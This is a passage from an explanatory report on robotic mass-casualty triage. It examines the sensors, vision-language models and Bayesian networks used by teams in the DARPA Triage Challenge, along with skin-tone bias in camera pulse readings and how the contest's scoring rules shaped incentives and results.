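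A second dataset supports this explanation. Level 5 was the rare group there, at 0.21% of the records, and the network scored 98% on it but only 64% on level 1. In both datasets, the network did best on the level with the highest share of artificial patients. Senthilkumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their level 1 data may not be representative.

The robot did not measure vital signs either. The 74% describes how well the network sorted hospital records, in which staff had entered the vital signs. The team tried the robot itself only in a controlled outdoor demonstration and ran the disaster search in a software simulation. Asking about symptoms also works worst for the casualties who need help most, since many of them cannot answer.

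### The Pennsylvania system, which looked for wounds

Hughes and colleagues relied much more on images. Their main tool was a vision-language model, a program that answers written questions about pictures. Companies train such models on huge general collections, so a team with few pictures of injuries can adapt one instead of training its own. In the first year of the contest, the team adapted a model using about 50 simulated casualties. The model was too large for the robots' computers, so the robots sent photographs to a base station. This took up to 30 seconds per casualty and became a bottleneck.

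For the second year, the team collected data on about 500 casualties and used a smaller model that ran on the robots. The model worked better with short yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a head injury, than with one long prompt. The robot reported an injury if the model answered "yes" for any one image. This rule catches wounds visible from only one side, but one bad photograph can cause a false alarm.

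The team compared this model with two other image programs and used whichever did best on each finding.

| Finding | Program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Head wound | Object detector with body-pose tracker | 83.5% |
| Whether the eyes are open | Vision-language model | 80.6% |
| Torso wound | Vision-language model | 74.6% |
| Arm wound | Vision-language model | 68.7% |
| Leg wound | Vision-language model | 64.2% |
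| Severe bleeding | Classifier built on a general image encoder | 50.5% |

For severe bleeding, probably the most urgent item in the table, the best program did about as well as a coin toss. Its lead over the vision-language model, which scored 47.8%, may also be due to chance. The vision-language model's percentages are all consistent with a test set of 67 cases, too few for a difference of a few points to mean much.

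The first-year robots estimated heart rate with a published neural network whose readings looked reasonable beside those of a chest belt. The team later found that the network tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was, which is usually close to correct for a healthy volunteer at rest. A casualty whose heart was racing at 130 after heavy blood loss would have received a normal reading.

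DARPA's contest used manikins as well as actors, and most manikins should have a heart rate of zero, so the vision-language model also classified each casualty as a person or a manikin. At a real disaster, this step could only do harm, for example by classifying a pale, motionless person as a manikin.

### The Bayesian network, which filled in gaps

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) addresses a later stage, when the robot combines its findings. The system from Elenberg's team at Carnegie Mellon used three four-legged robots and two drones. Separate detectors assessed bleeding, wounds and alertness, and a Bayesian network combined the results.

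A Bayesian network is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete description of a casualty is then the product of one entry from each table:

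P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The nine relevant findings are severe bleeding, respiratory distress, wounds in four areas (head, torso, arms and legs), and three kinds of alertness (eyes, speech and movement). The network can calculate in both directions along an arrow, so an amputated leg makes severe bleeding more likely, and vice versa.

Rusiecki and colleagues had no suitable data from mass-casualty incidents, so they took the probabilities from three experts, each with more than ten years in emergency medicine. Engineers interviewed the experts one by one, drafted a network and turned their phrases into numbers. A strong link, such as "a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding", became a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. A moderate link became 0.4 to 0.6, and a weak one stayed close to the baseline. The engineers set the chance of closed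 eyes after a head wound at 0.7. The experts then criticised the draft and the engineers adjusted it. Anyone can inspect the resulting numbers, but they are based on the experts' phrases rather than counts of patients.

When a sensor fails, the network sums the probabilities over every value the missing finding could have had. It still uses the remaining evidence and also estimates the missing finding.

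The team tested this on 20 casualties in two contest runs and excluded a third run because of a hardware failure. Each casualty required nine findings, for a total of 180.

| Finding | Detectors alone: correct / answered | With the network: correct / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head wound | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Torso wound | 0 / 0 | 11 / 19 |
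| Leg wound | 8 / 14 | 11 / 19 |
| Arm wound | 3 / 14 | 8 / 19 |
| Eyes | 0 / 1 | 8 / 19 |
| Speech | 3 / 8 | 7 / 19 |
| Movement | 0 / 0 | 8 / 19 |
| Total | 25 / 55 | 96 / 171 |

The share of the 180 possible answers that were correct rose from 14% to 53%. Rusiecki and colleagues call this triage accuracy, but it measures how many findings were right rather than how many casualties were put in the right category. Most of the gain came from answering more often, since accuracy among the answers given rose only from 46% to 56%.

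The network added 116 answers. If it left the detectors' own answers unchanged, 71 of the new ones (61%) were correct, so the inferred findings were more reliable than the observed ones. This is partly because the detectors were poor, but some findings may also have been easy to guess. No detector reported anything about head wounds, yet the network was right for 15 of 19 casualties. If 15 of them had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" would have done equally well. The network beat random guessing on every finding, but always giving the most common answer would be a harder standard to beat.

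The detectors also gave the network less information than it could have used. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025), an earlier account of the same tests, reports that different teams supplied the detectors as closed modules that produced labels without confidence scores. The network could use a label to fill gaps elsewhere, but it treated every label as fact and could not identify a wrong one. The team plans to let confidence affect each sensor's weight.

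### One casualty, step by step

An example with invented numbers shows what confidence would add. Suppose 20 of every 100 casualties at a scene are bleeding severely, and a blood detector gives an alarm for 80% of them and for 10% of the other casualties. That makes 16 correct alarms and 8 false ones. Since 16 of the 24 alarms are correct, an alarm raises the probability of severe bleeding from 20% to 67%, whereas a network that takes the label as fact would use 100%.

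The robot might then find a second cue, such as a severed limb, that is ten times as common in people who are bleeding severely as in people who are not. After the alarm, the odds of severe bleeding are 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. The second cue multiplies those odds by ten, to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

This multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that one cue doesn't make the other more likely, either among people who are bleeding or among people who aren't. Two camera programs viewing the same red jacket are not independent. If a jacket that causes a false alarm in the first program usually causes one in the second, then among people the first program flagged, the second might be only twice as likely to flag those who are bleeding as those who aren't. The probability of bleeding then rises from 67% to 80%. If the second program always repeats the first, the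 probability stays at 67%.

The detector must also be working for a missing alarm to lower the probability of bleeding. Of the 76 casualties for whom a working detector gives no alarm, four are bleeding, so the probability falls from 20% to about 5%. If the detector is broken, or mud covers the lens, the probability stays at 20%. Software that records both cases as "no bleeding detected" would cut the estimated risk to a quarter for a casualty the detector never examined.

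### Hidden bodies, darkness and movement

The sensors fail most often under the conditions that disasters produce. Hughes and colleagues found that their rPPG method often failed without a clear view of skin, and took about 45 seconds even when it worked. One of their radars could measure breathing from the front of the chest but not from the side. Many of the people a triage robot most needs to assess will be lying down, but in Rampure and colleagues' tests, robots with cameras about 60 cm above the ground lost track of people lying more than six metres away. From that height, a body on the ground looks too short for the software to find the shoulders and hips.

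Ordinary colour cameras do not work in darkness, and the alternatives differ in range. Rampure and colleagues' low-light camera worked at up to eight metres for people standing or sitting, a near-infrared camera with its own lamps at up to six metres, and their thermal camera only at two metres. The thermal camera was a cheap, low-resolution model, so a better one may reach further. These distances show only where the software found a regular signal. The volunteers wore no reference sensor, and the researchers compared the readings with the breathing pattern they had asked for.

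Movement interferes with nearly every method. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, a person's movements could mask the heartbeat on radar, and twitching was enough to make an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, fail. The team had the robot ask people to keep still, but people in severe pain may not be able to, and those who are confused may not understand the request. Rampure and colleagues' robots stood still while measuring.

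Combining sensors helps, but the combined system can depend much more on one sensor than another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated heart rate from a camera and radar together in *CardiacMamba*, with an average error of 0.96 beats a minute. When they added noise to the video, the error rose to 2.15, compared with 8.54 for a version that used only the camera. Losing the radar hardly changed the error, but losing the camera raised it to 11 beats a minute. A version built for radar alone had an error of 5.2. A robot that works at night therefore needs software designed for the sensors that work in the dark.

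### Skin tone

Camera-based pulse measurement tends to be less accurate on dark skin because melanin absorbs light and weakens the signal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Tone and Gender* (Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, 2020) combined three datasets with 73 people and found that average performance dropped significantly for the darkest skin type. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) cites an earlier comparison by Dasari and colleagues that grouped people on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

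| Method | Average error, types I–III | Average error, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional colour-based | 5.2 beats a minute | 14.1 beats a minute |
| Deep learning | 6.0 beats a minute | 9.5 beats a minute |

The rPPG method that the Pennsylvania team tried belongs to the first group. The training data is part of the problem. Bondarenko and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that the most popular datasets consist mainly of light-skinned people. They had to estimate skin tone from ethnic labels, which is imprecise, but the imbalance is large.

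Better data can apparently help a lot. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (2025) reports accurate readings for all skin groups in a study where people with the darkest skin type made up 22% to 38% of each set of participants. But a robot several metres from a dusty casualty lacks the good view of the face that a phone has in normal use. Adding radar can also reduce the difference in error between light and dark skin. On Zhao and colleagues' data, that difference was 4.42 beats a minute for an older camera method and 0.26 for their combination of camera and radar.

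An error of 14 beats a minute would not change a START category, because START doesn't use heart rate. But it could matter a great deal in a system that treats a fast heartbeat as a sign of blood loss.

### Actors and make-up

Engineers cannot collect thousands of pictures of people bleeding to death, so they train and test their models on actors. Hughes and colleagues put make-up wounds on volunteers and manikins. A model trained this way may learn the colour and shine of stage blood, or where make-up artists tend to put it, and testing it on more make-up wounds would not reveal the problem.

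An actor's vital signs also don't match the painted injury. A volunteer with a fake severed leg has a normal pulse and breathes calmly unless told otherwise, so a model could learn that terrible wounds go with healthy vital signs. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British battlefield system that combines drone video with chest-worn sensors and leaves the final decision to a person. Its casualties were healthy cadets acting out injuries, so the researchers made their vital signs more realistic by altering them with a model trained on intensive care patients. They treated an arm injury as "bleeding" and a collapse as "cardiac arrest", although an arm injury often involves little bleeding and most people who collapse still have a heartbeat. The system recognised the acted behaviour with 85.7% accuracy, which is little evidence of how well it would recognise real wounds.

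### When to report "unknown"

A robot can avoid many errors by discarding readings it has little confidence in. Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, built a camera-based pulse estimator that gives each reading a confidence score, and tested it on 111 people. The average error over 10-second stretches was 4.06 beats a minute. Leaving out the least confident 20% of readings reduced it to 2.33, and leaving out half reduced it to 1.43. However, the robot still has to decide what to do about a person whose reading it discards.

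The label a robot should assign depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that missing a severe bleed does nine times as much harm as sending a medic to someone who isn't bleeding severely. If the needless trip counts as 1 unit of harm and *p* is the probability of severe bleeding, the expected harm is 1 − *p* for an urgent label and 9*p* for a lower one. The urgent label is better whenever *p* is above 10%, so the robot should label many people urgent who are probably not bleeding severely. In general, the threshold is the harm of a needless trip divided by the sum of the harms of the two mistakes.

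"Unknown" is useful as a third option if it leads to a second look, perhaps from another angle or by another robot. Suppose the second look adds a loss of 0.5, mostly for the time it takes, and settles the question. The expected losses, using the probabilities from the bleeding example, are as follows.

| Evidence | *p* | Urgent | Lower label | Second look | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
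| Detector works, no alarm | 5% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Lower label |
| Detector has failed | 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.50 | "Unknown", look again |
| Alarm | 67% | 0.33 | 6.00 | 0.50 | Urgent |
| Alarm and independent second cue | 95% | 0.05 | 8.57 | 0.50 | Urgent |

If no second look is possible, the casualty the broken detector could not assess should get the urgent label, because 20% is above the 10% threshold.

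The threshold should rise when medics are scarce, because needless trips then do more harm. If a miss is only twice as bad as a needless trip, the threshold is 33%, and the same casualty gets a lower label. The official who approves the triage rule should set this figure too.

All of this requires the robot's probabilities to match actual frequencies. Of the casualties to whom it gives a 20% chance of severe bleeding, about one in five should be bleeding severely. Nobody has shown that the Carnegie Mellon network's probabilities are this accurate. The contest also gave the network's designers little reason to report "unknown", because a blank and a wrong answer both scored zero, so a guess could only help. At a real disaster, a wrong "no severe bleeding" is worse than a blank, because it gives a medic reason not to hurry.

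The position of "unknown" on the medic's list also affects how long casualties wait. If camera readings are less reliable on dark skin, a robot that reports "unknown" when it lacks a reliable reading will do so more often for dark-skinned casualties. This does them little harm if medics treat "unknown" as a reason to check soon, but if the display puts "unknown" below every known case, they wait longest because of a weakness in the camera. Mishra found that ordinary uncalibrated video does not reliably show a person's skin tone, so the robot cannot easily correct for this itself.

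## The DARPA Triage Challenge: how robots were tested and how they scored

The Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon teams built their robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from November 2023 to November 2026. DARPA wanted better "signatures" of injury, meaning signs that sensors can measure, such as blood spreading across clothing or a gasping breath. It prioritised these signs, and the software that detects them, over new sensors or robots. In DARPA (2025), Jeremy Pamplin, the retired army doctor who managed the programme, calls today's triage methods "time consuming and fragile".

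Teams could enter a systems contest, with robots and drones on a physical course, or a data contest, with software that worked on patient records. A virtual contest in a simulated world ended after the first year.

### On the course

The casualties were actors and manikins. Teams knew only the general setting beforehand, such as a collapsed building after an earthquake. In the final, ground robots had to stay at least 2 metres from every casualty. The minimum distance for drones rose with their weight, from 1 metre for those under 175 grams to 10 metres for those over 5 kg, so a drone big enough to carry good sensors had to use them from further away. Hitting a casualty ended the run.

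DARPA also barred teams from using the internet during a run, because networks often fail after a disaster. Teams therefore had to run large image models on computers they brought along. Robots could not light the course at night, and team members could not talk to casualties through a robot's loudspeaker.

The courses became harder each year. In 2024, eleven teams faced a plane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield in Perry, Georgia (DARPA, 2024). In 2025 they returned for a C-130 crash by day and an ambush at night, with smoke, walking casualties and injuries that could worsen if nobody assessed them in time. DARPA held the final at Disaster City in Texas, where obstacles could include stairs, multi-storey buildings and casualties under a shallow layer of rubble.

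### The first two years

DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives full scores for 2024 and 2025. The table leaves out three teams that competed only in 2024 and scored between 9 and 31.

| Team | 2024 | 2025, crash by day | 2025, ambush at night | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
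| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 62.0 | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 14.5 | 33 | 110 | 143 |
| Robotika | did not compete | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage) is the team from the research organisation Battelle. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, was the top university team in both years, according to the university's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. Only self-funded teams could win prize money before the final, so Coordinated Robotics won the largest prize each year although it never came first.

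The scores are points, not percentages, and the jump from 92.5 to 728 comes from a change in the scoring rather than better robots. In 2024, each of the eleven teams received three run scores, and 13 of those 33 scores were zero, meaning the machines failed completely on those runs.

In 2025 the ranking depended heavily on the scene. DART, the overall winner, was far ahead at the crash but fourth at night, while UAS-DTU went from sixth at the crash to second at night. A buyer who saw only the total scores would miss these differences, though luck may account for some of them because each score comes from a single run.

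DARPA's *Systems Competition* sets out what earned points that year. A complete and correct first report on one casualty was worth 25 points before bonuses for speed: 5 for the position, 4 each for severe bleeding and respiratory distress, 6 for alertness, 4 for wounds and 2 for vital signs. Bleeding and breathing together therefore counted most. A robot lost 2 points for a wrong answer about severe bleeding, whether it missed a bleed or reported one that wasn't there, and 1 point for a wrong answer about a head wound.

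### The four tests of the final

For 2026, DARPA replaced the single long report with four separate tests, called gates. The best teams then advanced to runs with medics.

| Test | What the robots had to do | What earned points | Minimum for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Report casualties' positions within 15 minutes | Casualties found, and how early | 60% of casualties found, with the robots steering themselves at least 60% of the time |
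| Rapid triage | Put casualties into five classes within 5 minutes | Correct classes, and how early | 60% of classes correct |
| Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | Correct answers, at any time in the run | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
| Accurate vitals | Measure heart rate and breathing rate | Heart rate within 5 beats a minute, breathing within 3 breaths a minute | Both rates correct for three casualties |

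Each test gave a score from 0 to 100, and a report earned points only if the robot sent a picture with it.

### Finding people quickly

In the finding test, the scorer subtracts half the number of false reports so far from the number of casualties found so far, and repeats this every five seconds. The score is the sum of these results, as a percentage of what a team would get by finding every casualty immediately.

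*S* = 100 × Σ (*L*ᵢ − 0.5 × *K*ᵢ) / (*C* × *T*)

Here *C* is the number of casualties and *T* is the number of five-second intervals in the run. *L*ᵢ is the number of casualties found by interval *i*, and *K*ᵢ is the number of false reports by then. DARPA rounds the result and counts negative results as zero.

Suppose a course has 10 casualties. A 15-minute run has 180 intervals, so the highest possible sum is 10 × 180 = 1,800. The robots find five people at minute 3, report a nonexistent casualty at minute 6, and find three more people at minute 9.

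- The first five people count for the remaining 144 intervals, which gives 5 × 144 = 720.
- The next three count for 72 intervals, which gives 3 × 72 = 216.
- The false report costs half a casualty for 108 intervals, or 54.

The sum is 882, and 882 / 1,800 gives a score of 49. That score is better than it sounds, because these robots found 80% of the casualties, well above the minimum for a prize. If they had also found the last two people at minute 14, the score would have risen by only about one point, even though nobody would otherwise have known those two people were there.

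The half weight also determines how sure a robot should be before it reports a casualty. If a sighting has probability *p* of being real, reporting it changes the score by *p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*) on average, so reporting raises the expected score whenever *p* is above one third. This threshold suits a designer who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a needless trip. DARPA also capped the number of casualties a team could report, without revealing the cap, to discourage guessing.

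### Five classes and no expectant

The rapid triage test used the same formula but counted correct classes instead of people found. Teams received the casualties' positions in advance.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Urgent, hemorrhage | Seems to have life-threatening bleeding that needs treatment within 5 minutes |
| Urgent, airway | Seems to have a life-threatening airway or breathing problem that needs treatment within 10 minutes |
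| Non-urgent, ambulatory | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated, and can walk |
| Non-urgent, stationary | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated, but cannot walk |
| Deceased | No chest movement and no response |

DARPA focused on bleeding and airway injuries because medics have the training and equipment to treat them during primary triage. It refers readers to Remley and colleagues for more on its definitions.

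The five classes do not include "expectant." The burned man from the START and SALT example breathes 36 times a minute, and DARPA counts any rate above 35 as respiratory distress, so the correct answer for him is "urgent, airway" however poor his chances of survival. This suits a robot meant to show medics whom to examine first, but a high score is not evidence that the robot could judge who is beyond saving.

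A robot cannot open an airway, so it cannot tell whether some casualties in the "deceased" class are actually dead. A silent, motionless casualty whose tongue blocks the airway fits DARPA's definition of deceased, and a robot that cautiously called for a medic, as the violet code requires, would lose points.

### Every casualty counts the same

The 2026 rapid triage score no longer gave bleeding the extra weight it had in 2025. Suppose three of ten casualties are bleeding severely, the other seven are not urgent, and two programs each label all ten at minute 1 of the five-minute run.

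| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeds recognised, of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-urgent casualties classed correctly, of 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Score | 44 | 44 |

Both programs get seven right and three wrong with four minutes left. Both pass the 60% minimum, and each scores (7 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 × 4) / (10 × 5) = 44%. Program 1's errors leave three people to bleed to death, while Program 2's send medics on three needless trips.

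The calculation assumes that a wrong class subtracts half a point. DARPA's wording is inconsistent. According to one sentence, wrongly assessed casualties add nothing to the score, but the formula subtracts points for them, and DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* confirms that false assessments lower the score. The two programs tie under either reading.

Scoring by speed also rewards teams for classifying the easiest casualties first when every casualty is worth the same. A drone can classify a person standing in the open in seconds but may need a minute for someone lying face down. A medic using SALT instead goes first to people who lie still.

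Despite the time pressure, a robot could sometimes score higher by waiting. Suppose its confidence in a casualty's class is 70% at minute 1. Another minute of observation would raise its expected score if confidence rose to 90%, but not if it rose only to 80%. Teams could not correct or withdraw a report after sending it.

DARPA partly made up for the equal weights by basing a fifth of the score in the runs with medics on whether severely injured people were treated in time. A team that wanted only the rapid triage prize had no such incentive.

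### Injuries and evacuation

The trauma assessment score is the average of three parts: injuries, alertness and evacuation priority. For injuries, the scorer divides correct reports by the sum of correct reports, false reports and missed injuries. If casualties have ten injuries between them, a robot that reports six correctly, reports two more on uninjured parts of the body and misses four scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 50%.

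This is a stricter measure than the accuracy figures teams often report, since a robot gets no credit for correctly reporting that an arm is unhurt. A program that always answered "no wound" would score zero. DARPA was lenient in other ways, accepting the left arm for the right and treating burns, open wounds and closed wounds as one type.

For alertness and evacuation, a wrong answer costs exactly as much as a blank, which again rewards guessing over reporting "unknown".

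Evacuation priority depended almost entirely on alertness and walking.

| Priority | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alive, but neither moves nor makes a sound |
| 2 | Both movement and speech are abnormal |
| 3 | Alertness counts as normal, but the person cannot walk |
| 4 | Able to walk, or dead |

The living casualties who respond least therefore get the first places on the helicopter. DARPA describes priority 1 as a suspected life-threatening injury that needs rapid evacuation. Putting the least responsive first resembles the rule of helping the worst-off first, and it makes some sense because a person who has stopped responding may die soon without surgery. But the ranking doesn't depend on how much evacuation would help. Frykberg lists severe head injury as an example of an expectant case, yet under DARPA's rule an unresponsive person with that injury would leave before an alert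 patient with a far better chance of being saved. DARPA probably also uses alertness because a robot can test it from two metres away by speaking and watching.

The definitions also have a gap. Suppose the burned man groans but his limbs are still, so his speech is abnormal and his movement is absent. A casualty is "unresponsive" only if both are absent and "abnormal" only if both are abnormal, and everyone else counts as normal. Read literally, the rules put him in priority 3, behind a man who groans and twitches. This is presumably an oversight, and the judges may have handled such cases sensibly, but a program written to match the definitions exactly would make the mistake in every such case.

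### Heart rate and breathing

For vital signs, DARPA compared the heart rate the robot reported with the true rate over the preceding 10 seconds, and the breathing rate it reported with the true rate over the preceding 60 seconds. Actors would keep still for up to 30 seconds if the robot asked them to and they were able.

If a robot counts breaths for 10 seconds, miscounting by one makes its rate wrong by six breaths a minute, which exceeds DARPA's tolerance of three. Over 30 seconds, the same mistake makes the rate wrong by only two. An error within the tolerance can still change a person's START category. If a robot reports 32 breaths a minute for someone who takes 29, DARPA counts the answer as correct, but START would class the person as immediate because the reported rate is above 30.

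It can also be easy to guess a heart rate to within five beats. The Pennsylvania team's first network tended to give everybody a normal resting rate, which would have been correct for many healthy actors. DARPA countered this by having casualties at different levels of activity. Even so, getting both rates right for three people is a low minimum.

### Who won the single tests

| Prize in November 2026 | Team | Amount |
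|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | DART | $12,500 |
| Rapid triage | DART | $12,500 |
| Trauma assessment | DART | $12,500 |
| Accurate vitals | RoboScout | $12,500 |
| Best self-funded team over all four | UAS-DTU | $300,000 |
| Second-best self-funded team | Guardian Angel | $150,000 |

DARPA's list of winners gives names and prize money but no scores. The prizes required minimum scores and DARPA paid every prize, so DART's robots should have found at least 60% of the casualties, and put at least 60% in the right class and 60% in the right evacuation priority. We can't tell from this whether the figures were 61% or 95%, or which casualties the robots got wrong.

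A score of 60% would be unimpressive. Responders using START chose the right category for 73% of casualties in the studies that Franc and colleagues pooled, although the categories were different and the responders could use their hands. On a small course, a program could also reach 60% by luck. With 20 casualties, a program that is right half the time in the long run would score at least 60% in about one run out of four.

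DART won three of the four tests, yet RoboScout beat it to the $1.5 million grand prize in the runs with medics.

### Predicting treatment from patient records

The data contest dealt with secondary triage and used records of real patients. DARPA's *Data Competition* describes trauma-centre records with more than 500 variables, covering the period from transport by ambulance or helicopter until four hours after admission. Over the first two years, teams worked with more than 6,000 cases, according to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*.

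The software received each patient's data in stages and had to predict at each stage which life-saving interventions would follow. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* lists the interventions that counted, which go well beyond what a medic can do at the roadside. They include blood transfusion and opening the skull as well as tourniquets and chest decompression. The scorer ignored treatments that came almost immediately after the prediction, because a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. DARPA also added noise and cut off some sensors to imitate conditions in the field.

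In 2025 the teams ran their software three times, with less information each time. These were the five best, with higher scores being better.

| Team | Expanded records | Basic records | Vital signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAI | 25.87 | 25.99 | 25.53 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 26.40 | 25.05 | 24.40 |
| AI-TEMPO | 24.24 | 24.50 | 23.86 |
| CRITIC | 22.56 | 21.39 | 22.26 |
| LENS | 18.53 | 19.76 | 21.88 |

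MSAI's software did almost as well with vital signs alone as with the full records, and LENS's software did better with vital signs alone. This is encouraging for disasters, where nobody has time to fill in a chart, but it may also mean that the teams had not yet learned to use the rest of the record. Two other teams scored exactly 16.67 in all three runs, which looks like a default score or a program that gave the same answer for every patient. Another two teams finished below them.

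The 2026 final had three tasks. In "first look", the software used data from the first five minutes of care before hospital to predict treatments that a patient might need hours later. In "continuous triage", it predicted treatments needed in the next 20 minutes. The third task was to adjust the recommendations to the medical resources available. Disruptors won the $1 million grand prize, and OCA-SENTINEL won $300,000 as runner-up. DARPA's list again did not include scores.

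The resources task is closer than anything in the four robot tests to the SALT criterion of whether a patient is likely to survive with current resources. A program may predict that six patients need blood when there is enough for two. That prediction doesn't determine who should get the blood, because the patient most certain to need a transfusion may not be the one who would benefit most.

The records also show what doctors did, which is not always what patients needed, so software trained on them can learn the same kind of bias as a model trained on Memorial's records. This is less likely at trauma centres because they have ample supplies, but their records leave out people who died before reaching one, who are among those disaster triage is meant to save.

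### From actors to patients

The contest provides its strongest evidence on how well robots find people. An actor lying behind a wall in smoke is about as hard to see as an injured person in the same place, and robots that can cross the course's rubble and stairs can probably cross similar ground elsewhere. DARPA gave competitors the same scenarios, and outside partners, including the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, helped verify the results. Comparing DART with RoboScout is therefore much fairer than comparing results that two teams report in their own papers.

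Some conditions were harder than in a real disaster. Robots on the course could not switch on a lamp or move closer than two metres to a casualty, as they could after an earthquake. Other conditions were easier, because staff wore yellow vests so that robots would not report them as casualties, and the organisers expected no extreme heat, uncontrolled fire or hazardous materials.

The evidence is weakest on how well robots judge injuries, because the correct answers depend on what make-up and acting can show. DARPA defined severe hemorrhage as visible active bleeding, or blood on at least four regions of the body. A woman with a ruptured spleen may have no blood on her. If she can sit and talk, a robot that classes her as non-urgent has followed the definition correctly, even though she may die within hours. The definition would also count a man covered in somebody else's blood as severely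 bleeding.

The four tests also did not have medics triage the same casualties on their own, so the scores cannot show whether a robot does better than a paramedic using START.

Neither contest scored a robot's camera or radar on a badly injured person, because the systems contest used acted injuries and the data contest, which used real ones, had no robots. A trauma centre could begin to fill that gap by pointing the same instruments at arriving patients, with their consent where possible, and comparing the readings with those from the bedside monitors.

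## Robots and medics together: the deciding rounds of the DARPA challenge

The four single tests of the final involved no medics. For the $1.5 million grand prize, a team also had to help medics reach people whose condition changed during the run. DARPA admitted the best four teams from the single tests, as long as they had a working display for medics and their robots had steered themselves for at least 60% of each run. Each team then had two runs by day and two by night. DARPA added a team's best day score to its best night score, and the top two teams each had a single run in the championship on 13 November 2026.

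### One run from start to finish

A team of six people sets up with up to ten drones and ground robots, sometimes more than 100 metres from the course entrance. DARPA gives them the boundaries their machines must stay inside, but the disaster scene covers a smaller, unmarked part of that area. They also learn how many seats the first evacuation vehicles have, between 4 and 12.

For the first ten minutes, the drones search without medics, and no casualty's condition changes. At minute 10, the medics may enter, and every casualty with a life-threatening injury starts to deteriorate. DARPA has set a deadline for each of these casualties, after which treatment comes too late.

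Suppose a drone has spotted a woman bleeding heavily in a car, and the bleeding must be stopped by minute 16 to save her. A medic who needs two minutes to stop it must reach her by minute 14. DARPA tracks the medics' positions and counts a casualty as treated if a medic arrives with enough time left to treat them. The score therefore depends on reaching the woman in time, not on how well the medic ties the tourniquet. Medics may also treat people with lesser injuries, but the team earns no points for it.

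When a casualty dies during the run, the team's system can get the casualty's location from DARPA's computer, which saves medics an unnecessary trip. No one provides this information at a real disaster.

The system also has to fill the evacuation seats, ideally with people in priority 1, who are alive but neither move nor make a sound. DARPA checks a team's evacuation priorities against the casualties' condition in the last five minutes of the run, and counts only the latest answer for each person. A man who was unresponsive at minute 12 may be talking by the end because a medic treated him. He would then no longer belong in priority 1, so the system has to reassess him or get an update from the medic.

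The ten-minute head start is the least realistic part of the run. People in DARPA's most urgent class need treatment for bleeding within five minutes. After a real tornado, some of them would die while the drones were still searching, but the contest did not count the head start toward their five minutes. This setup fits a scene that medics can't enter yet because they are still on the road or somebody is still shooting. The runs can't show whether medics who are already there should wait for the drones.

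### What the medics had in their hands

DARPA gave each team two smartphones, which the medics wore on their vests. Teams could use their own devices if the devices fitted the same mounts. The software was to run in ATAK or a similar application. ATAK is a map application for Android phones that soldiers use to see one another's positions. At a minimum, the software had to show where each casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and whether the person had severe bleeding or trouble breathing.

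That minimum leaves out several things a medic would want to know, such as the software's confidence in its assessments, when a robot last observed the person, and whether another medic is already on the way. Teams could add this information, and they had at least an hour before the runs to demonstrate the display to the medics. That was enough time for the medics to learn the buttons, but probably not to learn when the system tends to be wrong.

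Four teams had rehearsed with US Army medics in 2025, in what the University of Maryland calls the first test of its kind. The university's team, RoboScout, used a phone interface called HAIL that let medics track casualties found by the drones. Its robot dogs also had loudspeakers and microphones, so medics could talk with them even when pressing on a wound left no hand free for a phone.

### The score

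DARPA combined five measures. Here is an example in which the medics treat half of the people who would otherwise die during the run.

| Measure | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying casualties treated in time | 20% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rapid location | 25% | 0.6 | 15 |
| Rapid triage | 25% | 0.4 | 10 |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | 0.6 | 9 |
| Evacuation seats filled correctly | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5 |
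| Total | 100% | | 51.5, rounded to 52 |

Location and triage use the same formulas as the single tests, so faster work scores higher. DARPA measured location over 25 minutes and triage over 15. A team whose drones found everybody at minute 10 would score 15/25, or 0.6, for location. A team that classified everybody correctly at minute 9 would score 6/15, or 0.4, for triage. A team's robots could therefore give the medics a complete and correct list just before they walked in and still get the modest results in the table.

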